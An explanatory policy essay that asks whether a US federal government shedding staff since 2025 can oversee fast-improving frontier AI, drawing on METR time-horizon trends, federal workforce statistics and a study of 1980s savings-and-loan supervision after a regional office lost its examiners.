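# Can governments that are losing capacity oversee fast-moving AI?

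## What state capacity is, and how it can fall while AI speeds up

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A government with high capacity collects the taxes it levies, enforces the rules it passes and delivers the services it promises. Political scientists use the term mostly to compare whole countries, but it applies just as well to a single task, such as overseeing frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies that train these models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

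Some governments are losing staff while AI models improve several-fold a year. Nearly 378,000 employees left the US federal government in 2025 and about 127,000 joined it, according to the congressional audit figures in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Whether a shrinking government can still oversee AI depends on what it has lost, so state capacity needs a careful definition.

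### Capacity, authority, will and size

Legal authority is the power in law to demand information, forbid, order or punish. A government can have authority without capacity, or capacity without authority. If a parliament requires developers to report dangerous test results but funds no office to read the reports, the government has the authority to obtain them but not the capacity to use them. If a government employs forty scientists who could analyse a model but has no law requiring developers to hand one over, the scientists can study only what developers choose to share.

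Political will is separate from both capacity and legal authority. A ministry may have the inspectors and the statute it needs and still open no case, because the minister thinks the country benefits more from leaving the industry alone. A lack of staff, authority or will looks much the same from outside, since in each case nobody inspects anything. But the remedies differ, because hiring more inspectors does not make a reluctant minister act, and a new law does not help an agency that cannot use the law it already has.

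Capacity is also different from the size of government. A state can employ millions of people and spend heavily on pensions and hospitals, yet have nobody on its payroll who can evaluate a language model. A few dozen specialists can also do excellent work inside a government that mostly does not, forming what students of public administration call a pocket of effectiveness. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann drew a related distinction between despotic power, a ruling elite's power to impose its will on society, and infrastructural power, the ability to make a policy take effect throughout the country. A government that can ban a model overnight but cannot tell whether anyone obeys the ban has despotic power but lacks infrastructural power.

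Capacity also comes in kinds, and they do not rise and fall together:

- Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise money and spend it as intended.
- Administrative capacity consists of trained officials, records and routines, enough to apply a rule the same way twice.
- Coercive capacity is the ability to make the unwilling comply, in the end through courts and police.
- Technical capacity consists of the people, tools and access able to understand and test a technology.

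Overseeing frontier AI depends most on technical capacity, which even a rich government cannot simply buy. It can pay for staff and computers, but it can only get access to an unreleased model if the law requires it or the developer agrees.

Hollowing-out is the loss of an agency's staff, skill or functions while its legal duties stay in place. For example, the US tax agency, the IRS, had to process the 2026 season's returns whatever its staffing, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 the agency had brought in only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it expected to hire for the work. Hollowing-out is harder to notice than deregulation, in which a legislature removes the duty as well. Because hollowing-out leaves the law unchanged, the public may go on relying on a check that no longer happens.

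### Oversight as a chain of five steps

To oversee a developer, a government has to find out what the developer is doing, judge it, decide on a response, enforce the decision and correct its own mistakes. Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into hospital networks. Officials must learn that the model exists and has this ability, and judge how serious the ability is given the developer's safeguards. Someone with the authority to act must then choose a response, such as a delay or a limit on who may use the model. Inspectors must check that the developer complied and penalise it if it did not. If the order was based on a faulty test, or the developer has since changed the model, officials must notice and revise the order.

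A failure at any step can undo the rest. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, all five work together 0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%, of the time. If one step falls to 30%, the whole falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or about 20%. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that only to 30%, while bringing the weak step halfway back, to 60%, would raise it to 39%. When the weak step is at 30%, an extra percentage point there helps three times as much as an extra point at any other step.

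Moderate losses at every step can do as much harm as the collapse of one step. If cuts lower the chance of success at each of five steps from 90% to 70%, the whole chain works 17% of the time, slightly less often than when one step becomes very unreliable and the other four stay at 90%.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. In real agencies, they will not be. Five steps at 90% could all succeed as much as 90% of the time if the same hard cases defeat every step, or as little as 50% of the time if each step fails on different cases. The 59% and 20% figures are therefore illustrations. Under any assumption, however, a chain with one step at 30% cannot work more than 30% of the time, no matter how good the other steps are.

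### The pace of AI against the pace of a hire or a rule

The most widely used measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve gives a chance of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), which is one half when *t* = *h*. The exponent *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks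 get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. After *m* months at that pace, horizons would be 2 to the power *m*/3.6 times as long.

Government moves more slowly than AI. *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026), from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), lists the time to hire a federal employee as 101 days, a fiscal 2024 baseline that OPM wants to reduce to 80 days. The trade publication MeriTalk describes the 101-day figure as the governmentwide average.

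| Government task | Time taken | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Hire one employee, at OPM's target | 80 days | 1.7-fold |
| Hire one employee, at the 2024 average | 101 days | 1.9-fold |
| Write one binding rule, if it takes a year | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Hire the expert first, then write the rule | about 15 months | 19-fold |

Meeting the hiring target would help only a little, because making a rule takes much longer than hiring. Testing is faster than either. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time to evaluate a new model, and horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks. A government that already has testers and access to the models can therefore roughly keep up with what models do. The delay comes from recruiting the testers and turning their findings into binding rules.

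The hiring figure deserves some suspicion because it averages over every kind of federal job, and a machine learning specialist may take longer to recruit than a clerk. Agencies also measure hiring time differently. *The watchdog gets watched* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits other agencies for Congress, had left certain data out of its time-to-hire figures and was inconsistent about when the process began. The inspector general of OPM, the agency charged with speeding up hiring, named staffing losses among OPM's top management issues for fiscal 2027, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026).

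*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With an error of up to 10%, horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold over a one-year rule. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not rule out with the available data.

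Equal multiples of task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes earlier growth in time horizons somewhat less impressive. This matters less for current growth, because the best models passed that range some time ago, and outside it equal multiples of task length add roughly equal difficulty.

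A more serious doubt is whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results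 useful.

So the tenfold figure probably overstates how fast AI is improving at messy work that calls for judgment. Regulators should take less comfort from this than employers might, because breaking into a computer system has a checkable result and is more like METR's cybersecurity tasks than like running an office.

A time horizon measures neither how dangerous a model is nor how long it can run unattended. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, because the test tasks come with clear instructions and suit someone new to a project. Danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how it tends to behave unsupervised, and two models with the same horizon can differ widely in all of these. If horizons rise tenfold during one rulemaking, risk need not rise tenfold, but a rule based on what models could do when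 drafting began will describe a much earlier generation by the time it takes effect. A simple duty to report accidents goes out of date more slowly because it does not refer to any level of ability.

### Three things "coexist" can mean

The claim that a weakening government and fast-moving AI can coexist has three readings, and evidence for one settles little about the others.

The claim that state capacity can fall while AI speeds up may mean only that both trends can continue at once, which is almost certainly true. Private firms pay for frontier AI, and a hiring freeze in a ministry does not slow a training run. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, citing Stanford University's AI Index.

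It may mean that oversight can stay adequate while both trends continue, which is a much stronger claim. The five steps must then work often enough and soon enough for the harm in question, so no single threshold exists. A success rate of 59% might be enough for misleading advertisements but would be alarming for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The arithmetic doesn't rule out adequate oversight by a shrinking government, since the losses might fall mostly on other agencies rather than on the people who carry out the five steps.

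Finally, it may mean that the combination is stable, in that it does not create pressures that would end it. This is different from oversight being adequate. Ten good examiners might cope this year and fall behind next year, as the models they test multiply and improve. A government might also check almost nothing for decades because no accident is ever large enough to force a change. Instability can lead to better or worse oversight. A disaster may push a legislature into rebuilding the capacity it let decline, or the remaining experts may leave for the developers, making rebuilding harder every year.

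### Weak institutions or an unknown destination?

Kim, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), argues that weak institutions don't fully explain the gap between governments and AI, calling it "structural rather than merely institutional". In Kim's account, Defense Department money, federal agencies and publicly funded universities built the foundations of the early internet, so the state understood the technology from the inside and could still steer it after private firms moved in. Private firms built the foundations of AI, and governments could no longer see where the technology was going.

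Kim also argues that the firms do not know where AI is going either, since they enlarge their models and observe what emerges. Nuclear power and aerospace were uncertain too, but they had endpoints that regulators could plan around. AI's endpoint is undetermined because it depends on choices that nobody has made yet. On this view, even a government that restored every lost post would have no definite endpoint to plan for.

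A good reply is that finding out also takes capacity. Somebody with skill and access has to run the tests, read the results and know which questions to ask. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what is involved. Anthropic gave METR's staff a high level of access so that they could assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. But it kept the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Officials who had only the published version did not see that evidence.

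But the same study partly supports Kim. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Access and skill narrowed the uncertainty, but researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still quite unsure how to fit the evidence together.

Kim's remedy also depends on state capacity more than the diagnosis suggests. It is modeled on the regulation of genetically modified organisms in the 1990s. Governments set the conditions under which modified organisms could enter the food supply, settled how to assess the risks, and decided who had to demonstrate safety before release, without trying to match the pace of biotechnology. Under this approach, a government doesn't have to predict the technology's course, and firms do much of the work. But someone in government must still be able to tell a sound safety case from a poor one.

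Proposals that start from uncertainty also depend on state capacity. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) addresses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": governments may lock in the wrong measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. Xavier proposes monitoring what models can do, deciding in advance which findings will trigger stricter controls, and reviewing the arrangements every quarter or half-year. The article presents no new data showing that this works. The approach would also need staff who can do the monitoring and reviews, so uncertainty about the future is a reason for more capacity.

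The two explanations can both be true, and the five-step chain shows how they would combine. Suppose AI is so hard to read that even the best-equipped government finds out what matters only 60% of the time. If each of the other four steps succeeds 90% of the time, its oversight works 39% of the time. For a government that has lost staff and finds out half as often, oversight works 20% of the time. Kim's argument bears on the 39% figure, and the loss of staff accounts for the drop to 20%.

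The two views differ on how large that drop is. If uncertainty about AI's course explains nearly all of the failure, well-staffed and depleted regulators should oversee the same models about equally badly. If capacity matters, the better-staffed regulators should learn of problems sooner and miss fewer of them. Older industries allow a cleaner test because regulators of banks and airliners knew fairly well what the technology was and where it was heading. When supervision failed there, uncertainty about the technology's course cannot have been the main cause.

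## The US federal workforce since 2025, and how state capacity is measured

Researchers have to distinguish depleted regulators from well-staffed ones before they can test whether the depleted ones do worse. Political scientists usually compare governments using indices built from surveys and expert ratings. Staff records are a cruder measure, but they are available sooner and are much more informative about the United States since 2025.

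### Three indices of state capacity

The World Bank publishes the best-known index, a government effectiveness score for almost every country. It covers the quality of public services, the quality of the civil service and its independence from political pressure, and how well the government makes and carries out policy. The Bank estimates these indirectly, by combining surveys of firms and households with ratings by organisations such as the Economist Intelligence Unit, which sells country assessments to businesses.

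The Bank's statistical model treats each rating as a noisy measure of a country's true, unobserved effectiveness, *g*. A source's rating is α + β(*g* + ε), where α and β convert to that source's own scale and ε is an error with standard deviation σ. The model undoes the conversion and combines the sources, weighting each in proportion to 1/σ² so that noisier sources count for less. The combined score has a standard error of 1/√(1 + Σ1/σ²), summing over the sources. For a country with six sources, each with σ = 0.5, the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2, about what the Bank reports for large countries. Each source has a weight of 4/25, so if one source alone lowers its rating by a full point after conversion, the country's score falls by only 0.16.

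Most scores lie between −2.5 and 2.5, with a world average of zero. In the early 2020s the United States, Britain, Germany and France all scored between about 1 and 1.4. Italy scored about 0.5, and China between 0.5 and 0.8, up from slightly below zero in the late 1990s. The standard errors are 0.2, so the order of the first four countries means little. If the errors in two years were independent, the American score would have to fall by almost 0.5, not much less than the gap between the United States and China, to show with 90% confidence that it had fallen. Errors probably persist between years, which would make somewhat smaller falls detectable.

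Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country whether public officials are rigorous and impartial. The experts, usually five or more per country, choose among five answers ranging from rampant arbitrariness to general respect for the law. A model adjusts for differences in the experts' strictness and consistency, and V-Dem publishes a range around each estimate. Before 2025 the experts rated the United States, Britain, Germany and France well above China. A mass resignation might not change a country's rating, since an office with half its staff can still treat similar cases the same way, but a political purge might lower it even if the government refilled every post.

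*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), by Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman, uses a wider range of evidence. It estimates the hidden variable that best accounts for about twenty indicators, including tax revenue, military spending, census-taking and ratings of the bureaucracy. On this measure, China is above the world average but below the large Western states. Some of the same ratings go into the World Bank's score, so agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The series also stops in 2015. The World Bank and V-Dem publish every year, but each edition describes the year before, and raters may not lower their scores until services have visibly deteriorated.

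None of the three assesses technical capacity, so a government can score well without employing anyone who can test an AI model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, comes closer to assessing it. The report uses 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. On some indicators, including the reporting of incidents and near misses, fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements.

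Qiao and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking. They relied on public information about laws, institutions and procedures, so a country can get credit for having an evaluation office even if nobody checked what its staff can do. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between legal authority and technical capacity, because governments seem to have found it easier to set up institutions than to acquire the skill to test models.

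### How many people the US government has lost

*‘Dumbsizing’* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026) uses records from OPM, the federal personnel office, to put the federal workforce's net loss at about 280,000 people, or 12.1%, between January 2025 and August 2026. Most of that loss came in a single twelve-month period, when about one employee in six left. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) gives a lower total, with a net loss of about 235,000 in 2025 and about 20,000 more by August 2026.

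The two totals differ mainly because Haddad counts only permanent staff. A loss of 280,000 at 12.1% implies a starting workforce of about 2.31 million, while Haddad's figures imply about 2.17 million. The difference is roughly 150,000 people on temporary or fixed-term appointments, and their number must have fallen by about 25,000, or one in six. These estimates are rough because they are small differences between large rounded numbers. Both counts fell by about 12%.

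Other counts use different dates and cover different people. *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026) counts most civilian jobs in the executive branch and compares December 2024 with December 2025. Axios' *Charted* (2026) uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll count, which includes postal workers and so starts from more than 3 million. The congressional audit, the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), covers 22 large agencies and counts only people in pay status. OPM's *Workforce Changes* subtracts departures from hires since 20 January 2025, but its latest month lacks some Defense Department records.

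| Count | Who it covers | Period | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSilver | Most executive-branch civilians | Dec 2024 to Dec 2025 | 237,652 (10.3%) |
| Government Accountability Office | 22 large agencies | Dec 2024 to 10 Jan 2026 | nearly 256,000 (11.3%) |
| Axios | Federal payroll, with postal workers | Jan to Nov 2025 | 271,000 (about 9%) |
| Haddad | Permanent staff only | Jan 2025 to Aug 2026 | about 255,000 (about 12%) |
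| Moynihan and colleagues | Permanent and temporary staff | Jan 2025 to Aug 2026 | about 280,000 (12.1%) |
| OPM | Hires minus departures, Defense incomplete | 20 Jan 2025 to Sept 2026 | 258,108 |

These differences hardly matter for the government as a whole, but they can be large for a single agency. NASA had shrunk by 6.3% by December 2025 in DeSilver's table, but by 20.7% on 10 January in the audit. The figures for the Environmental Protection Agency are 13.7% and 23.7%. Departures around the new year probably explain much of the gap, though the auditors also collected their data differently. Anyone using such figures to judge one regulator should first check the date and the method.

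OPM opened a new website for federal workforce data in January 2026 and updates it monthly. But DeSilver found that nearly half of the December 2025 records gave no job location or pay, and that OPM no longer published employees' race or gender. Heckman (2026) reports in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* that OPM then disabled public access to two dashboards while it reviewed the data behind them. Cuts have also hit the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau hard, and experts quoted by Heckman (2026) in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* expect replacing the lost expertise to take time.

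### The deferred resignation programme

Layoffs caused little of the decline. Of the nearly 378,000 departures in the audit, 83% were resignations or retirements and fewer than 2% were formal layoffs. About a third of the departures came through the deferred resignation programme, which OPM announced on 28 January 2025. Employees who agreed to leave by 30 September, or by the end of the year if they were due to retire, could stop working and stay on full pay until then. OPM now counts 141,084 participants. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the programme, estimates that it cost at least $11 billion.

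OPM's director, Kupor (2025), defended the programme as voluntary in *What They Got Wrong About the Deferred Resignation Program*. Moynihan and colleagues reply that many employees felt coerced, because OPM had also warned them that "the majority of federal agencies are likely to be downsized". Someone who turned down the offer might have lost the job anyway, without the months of paid leave.

Who accepted the offer matters more for state capacity. In a layoff, an agency has at least some say over whom it loses, but here the employees decided. Moynihan and colleagues argue from economic theory that people with more marketable skills would be more likely to leave, since they could expect to find other work, but they do not show that this happened. If it did, AI specialists would be among the most likely to go. OPM's *Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real* answers that the programme excluded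 national security, immigration enforcement and public safety, and that agency heads could exempt any other position they considered critical. Those exemptions let agencies choose which kinds of job to protect, but gave them much less control over which people left the jobs that stayed eligible.

OPM and the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, also disagree about how many departing employees the government replaced. According to MeriTalk, the Partnership matched 20,557 of them to a new hire in the same part of an agency and the same occupation. The replacements started on average 1.4 pay grades lower, and about 63% had never worked for the federal government. Agencies made 8,642 of the hires before the experienced employees in similar posts had left.

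OPM points out that 20,557 is only 14.7% of participants, and says the true number of replacements is probably lower because one occupational category can contain hundreds of different jobs. It also argues that outsiders bring useful experience, and that a workforce with so many older employees needs to develop new talent. OPM has the stronger case on the numbers, since the government plainly did not refill most of the posts. But that also means most of the lost staff time is permanently lost. Taxpayers gained if the posts were unnecessary, but OPM's figure is evidence of lasting damage if the government needed them. The replacement rate can't show whether it did.

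In September 2025, Kupor conceded that too many employees had resigned from some agencies, but said this was not the norm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Says Resignations Cut Too Deep for Some Agencies*. The Labor Department was then considering cancelling about 100 resignations in "mission-critical roles", and the IRS was rehiring some of the 26,000 employees who had accepted its resignation offer.

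### Engineers, scientists and IT staff

Between 20 January and the end of 2025, 19,519 employees left federal jobs in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Agencies laid off only about 450 of them. The net loss was 17,228, which implies about 2,300 hires, or one for every 8.5 people who left. Across the whole government, there was one hire for every three departures, according to DeSilver's figures.

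More than 10,000 federal employees with doctorates in science, engineering, mathematics or health left in 2025, or 14% of those employed at the end of 2024, according to a *Science* analysis reported by The Daily Beast. Their departure rate was close to that of all federal employees, about 15%, but their hiring differed. At 14 research-heavy agencies, 11 of these specialists left for every one who joined. APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026) reports that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% in one year, compared with 8% between 1998 and 2024.

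So technical staff, at least those with doctorates, do not seem to have left at an unusual rate. The government mostly failed to replace those who did leave. This is more hopeful than a mass departure would be, because a government can resume hiring fairly quickly. But a new recruit cannot immediately replace someone who has spent ten years learning an agency's systems.

None of these categories separately counts people who can evaluate frontier AI. IT management includes staff who maintain networks and support users, and a doctorate in chemistry does not qualify someone to test a language model. An agency could lose a thousand IT managers and keep a strong team of thirty machine learning specialists, or lose that team without a visible change in the totals. According to the audit, the Commerce Department, which contains the government's AI testing centre, shrank by 14.7%, but that figure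 is almost no guide to changes at the centre itself.

The administration's main response is the US Tech Force, which aims to recruit 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers. That is about 6% of the net loss of technology staff in 2025. The target is still ambitious by past standards, because the previous administration's AI hiring drive brought in about 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Around 6,000 people had applied by February 2026. In late May the programme had hired about 200 people and had only recently begun bringing them into government, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

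OPM told Nextgov/FCW that the government had lacked critical technology skills for years before this administration took office. That shortage is a good reason to recruit early-career technologists, whatever one thinks of the cuts. OPM has since widened the effort. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a government-wide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers. The cuts had worked against that goal. DeSilver found that the share of employees with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2% of the workforce to 10.3% in 2025. Max Stier, the Partnership's president, told Nextgov/FCW that some of the new programmes duplicate teams the administration had closed.

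The programme's design raises a separate problem for AI oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it lasts two years, has partners including OpenAI and Meta, and gives participants streamlined routes into private-sector jobs afterwards. Engineers with recent industry experience could teach an agency much about how developers work. But they would leave just as they came to understand the agency, and anyone assigned to oversee a developer might hesitate to offend a likely future employer.

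### Decline, redirection or both

Decline is a better description of 2025 than OPM's preferred one, which is that the government was reshaped, with money and people moved towards the administration's priorities. If 2025 had been mainly redirection, growth in favoured agencies should have offset much of the loss elsewhere. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) grew by about 7,500 people, or 36.1%, and Customs and Border Protection by about 1,000, but together they offset only about 3% of the losses in other agencies. All 22 agencies in the audit ended the year smaller, including Homeland Security, to which both immigration agencies belong.

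In 2026 redirection became more important. Haddad shows that people were leaving at about the usual rate, while permanent hiring from January to August was about a quarter below normal. Hiring recovered from about 7,000 people a month in the first four months to between 11,000 and 13,000 a month from May, but it was very uneven across agencies and occupations. NASA made nearly five times its usual number of permanent hires, while the Treasury made about 200 instead of more than 6,000. The government as a whole hired one food inspector instead of the usual 290 or so, and Veterans Affairs hired six disability claims examiners instead of about 1,000.

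Staffing gains do not always last. Three in ten of ICE's new officers had already left, and government attorneys were quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. Some of the recovery also relies on short-term staff. Of the 822 tax examiners the Treasury hired, 821 were on temporary or fixed-term appointments. The IRS had lost 31% of its tax examiners the year before.

The shift favours coercive capacity over other kinds. DeSilver found that border patrol and other enforcement occupations grew, while compliance inspection and support lost 2,177 people, food inspection 349 and aviation safety 141. Several agencies that oversee private firms shrank faster than the government as a whole. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost 18.0% of its staff, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 28.8% and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks, 14.2%. These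 agencies' legal duties did not shrink with their staff, so the losses look more like hollowing-out than deregulation.

Still, headcount measures a government's inputs rather than its results. An overstaffed agency could lose a tenth of its employees and do the same work, and some agencies hope that AI will take over some of their work. The administration's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, told Nextgov/FCW that there had been no major system disruptions "across the board". The outlet also reported that losing technology staff had stalled the overhaul of a public health system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed the modernisation of tax systems.

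Most of the available output figures suggest a loss of capacity. The IRS lost 4,566 customer service representatives through the deferred resignation programme, and average hold times rose 75% compared with the 2025 filing season, MeriTalk reports. Employees answered 31% of calls on the agency's busiest line. The Partnership also found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments, who audit and investigate their own departments, produced 6% fewer audits and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024, according to Government Executive. After a year of such upheaval, the drop in reports more likely reflects a reduced ability to look for wrongdoing than a decrease in wrongdoing.

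## Savings and loan supervision in the 1980s: a region loses its examiners

Counts of audits and answered calls measure how much less an agency does after losing staff, but not whether the firms it oversees behave differently. The best evidence on firms' behavior comes from American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent most of the money out as home mortgages. In 1983 one regional supervisor lost nearly all its field staff, but the thrifts it oversaw were still under the same federal rules as thrifts in other regions. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares the two groups. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same conclusions.

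### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington wrote the rules for federally chartered thrifts, and twelve regional Home Loan Banks supervised the thrifts. The Board's examiners checked thrifts' books for breaches of the rules but could not order them to write down bad loans. Supervisors from the regional banks visited thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed their directors to correct problems.

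The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and its headquarters had been in Little Rock since 1932. Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to move it to Dallas, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their own influence declined. In 1983 the Board approved the move and told the bank to make it "as rapidly as possible". The bank's president, Joseph Settle, had warned that people with a supervisor's skills would be hard to find in any job market. The bank moved that September, a few months after the approval, and gave its employees little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief.

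Most of the eleven who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, were field agents. They split the district's almost 500 thrifts along the Red River, about 250 each. Later in the crisis, a supervisor normally handled three thrifts.

Fewer of the federal examiners left, but the upheaval reduced their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the year after the move, and most of the examinations still done took part of a day instead of the usual several days. In fiscal 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. Rebuilding the staff was slow, partly because the White House budget office ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983 and the district needed an exemption to hire more examiners.

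### How the study isolates the loss of staff

Supervisors usually pay more attention to riskier firms, so a simple comparison of closely and loosely supervised firms can make supervision look harmful. Studying the resignations avoids this problem if their cause was unrelated to how risky the district's thrifts were, and there is good evidence that it was. The supervisors left because they did not want to live in Dallas. The campaign for the move was decades old, and its official purpose was better air connections. A survey of the district's thrifts before the move found that they neither clearly favoured nor opposed it.

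Kandrac and Schlusche compared the 167 federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district with those in the other eleven. They left out state-chartered thrifts because state rules varied. Their data run from the end of 1981 to June 1985, and they count December 1983 onwards as the "after" period. They measured risk by the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property loans, loans for buying and developing land, and subsidiaries that could enter businesses closed to the thrift itself. Regulators already knew such lending was dangerous. Until 1980 the Board had required capital of 7% or 8% against the two kinds of loan, compared with 3% for a mortgage on a family house.

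The method is called difference-in-differences. If *D* is the average share of risky assets in the ninth district and *O* the average elsewhere, the estimated effect is

(*D* after − *D* before) − (*O* after − *O* before).

For example, if the share rises from 10% to 15% in the district and from 7% to 8% elsewhere, the estimate is 4 percentage points. The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two groups and anything that affected all thrifts alike, such as a change in national interest rates. It does not remove a second shock that hit only the ninth district around the same time. The full version therefore adjusts for local incomes, unemployment and industry, and for each thrift's size and finances. It also relies on the two groups having followed parallel trends, as they did in the year before the move.

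### What the thrifts did

Averaged over the whole period after the move, risky lending in the ninth district rose by 3.3 percentage points more than elsewhere with all the adjustments, and by 5 points with none. The gap kept widening and exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The average American thrift then had a net worth of about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half the value of loans worth 7% of assets would have wiped out its net worth.

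The district's thrifts also grew by 15% to 21% more than the others. Their reported capital rose by about 0.3 percentage points of assets, so the unsupervised thrifts looked a little safer in their filed reports. But it rose only because they made more use of items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which the lenient rules of the time counted as capital. Without those items, their capital fell by about one percentage point.

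The same pattern appears after the 1980s. In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), Correia, Luck and Verner used confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that banks, especially troubled ones, often revised their accounts just after an examination. These revisions explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%. About 26% of thrifts outside the district failed, and a 30% increase in the odds would raise that rate to 31%. They attribute about 24 extra failures to the loss of staff and estimate that these cost the thrifts' federal insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

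The 30% and 24-failure figures are the study's least reliable. Its average effects on lending and capital imply that the odds rose by only about 13%, so the 30% is probably based on the larger effects reached by late 1985. The 24 failures are 5% of about 480 thrifts, so the study seems to have applied a result for federally chartered thrifts to the state-chartered majority as well. Applying 5% to the 167 thrifts in the study gives eight or nine failures.

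Failures in the district also cost the insurance fund more than comparable failures elsewhere, by about 30 percentage points as a share of the failed thrift's assets. Buyers took over fewer of the assets, which left the fund with more bad loans. The odds that a failed thrift had already been below the minimum capital level a year before it closed were about three times as high in the district, which suggests that officials were slow to act. But this comparison covers only failures from 1983 to 1990, with no data from before the district lost its examiners, so a regional slump could distort it more easily than the lending result.

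### The 1986 surge

At the beginning of 1986 the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, persuaded the other eleven districts to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. That is 1,500 weeks of work, or about three weeks for each thrift in the district. A veteran supervisor testified to the Senate that examinations more than tripled from 1985 and that many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year. Staff also tried to replace managers and sent the Justice Department more than 500 criminal referrals.

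The gap in risky lending stopped widening when the visiting examiners arrived, and it shrank in later years. Kandrac and Schlusche take this as further evidence that risk-taking depends on supervision. It is weaker evidence than the gap's earlier growth, because oil prices collapsed in the same months and would have discouraged new property lending in Texas regardless of supervision. Still, the visiting examiners achieved a great deal, given that they knew the thrifts only from the files.

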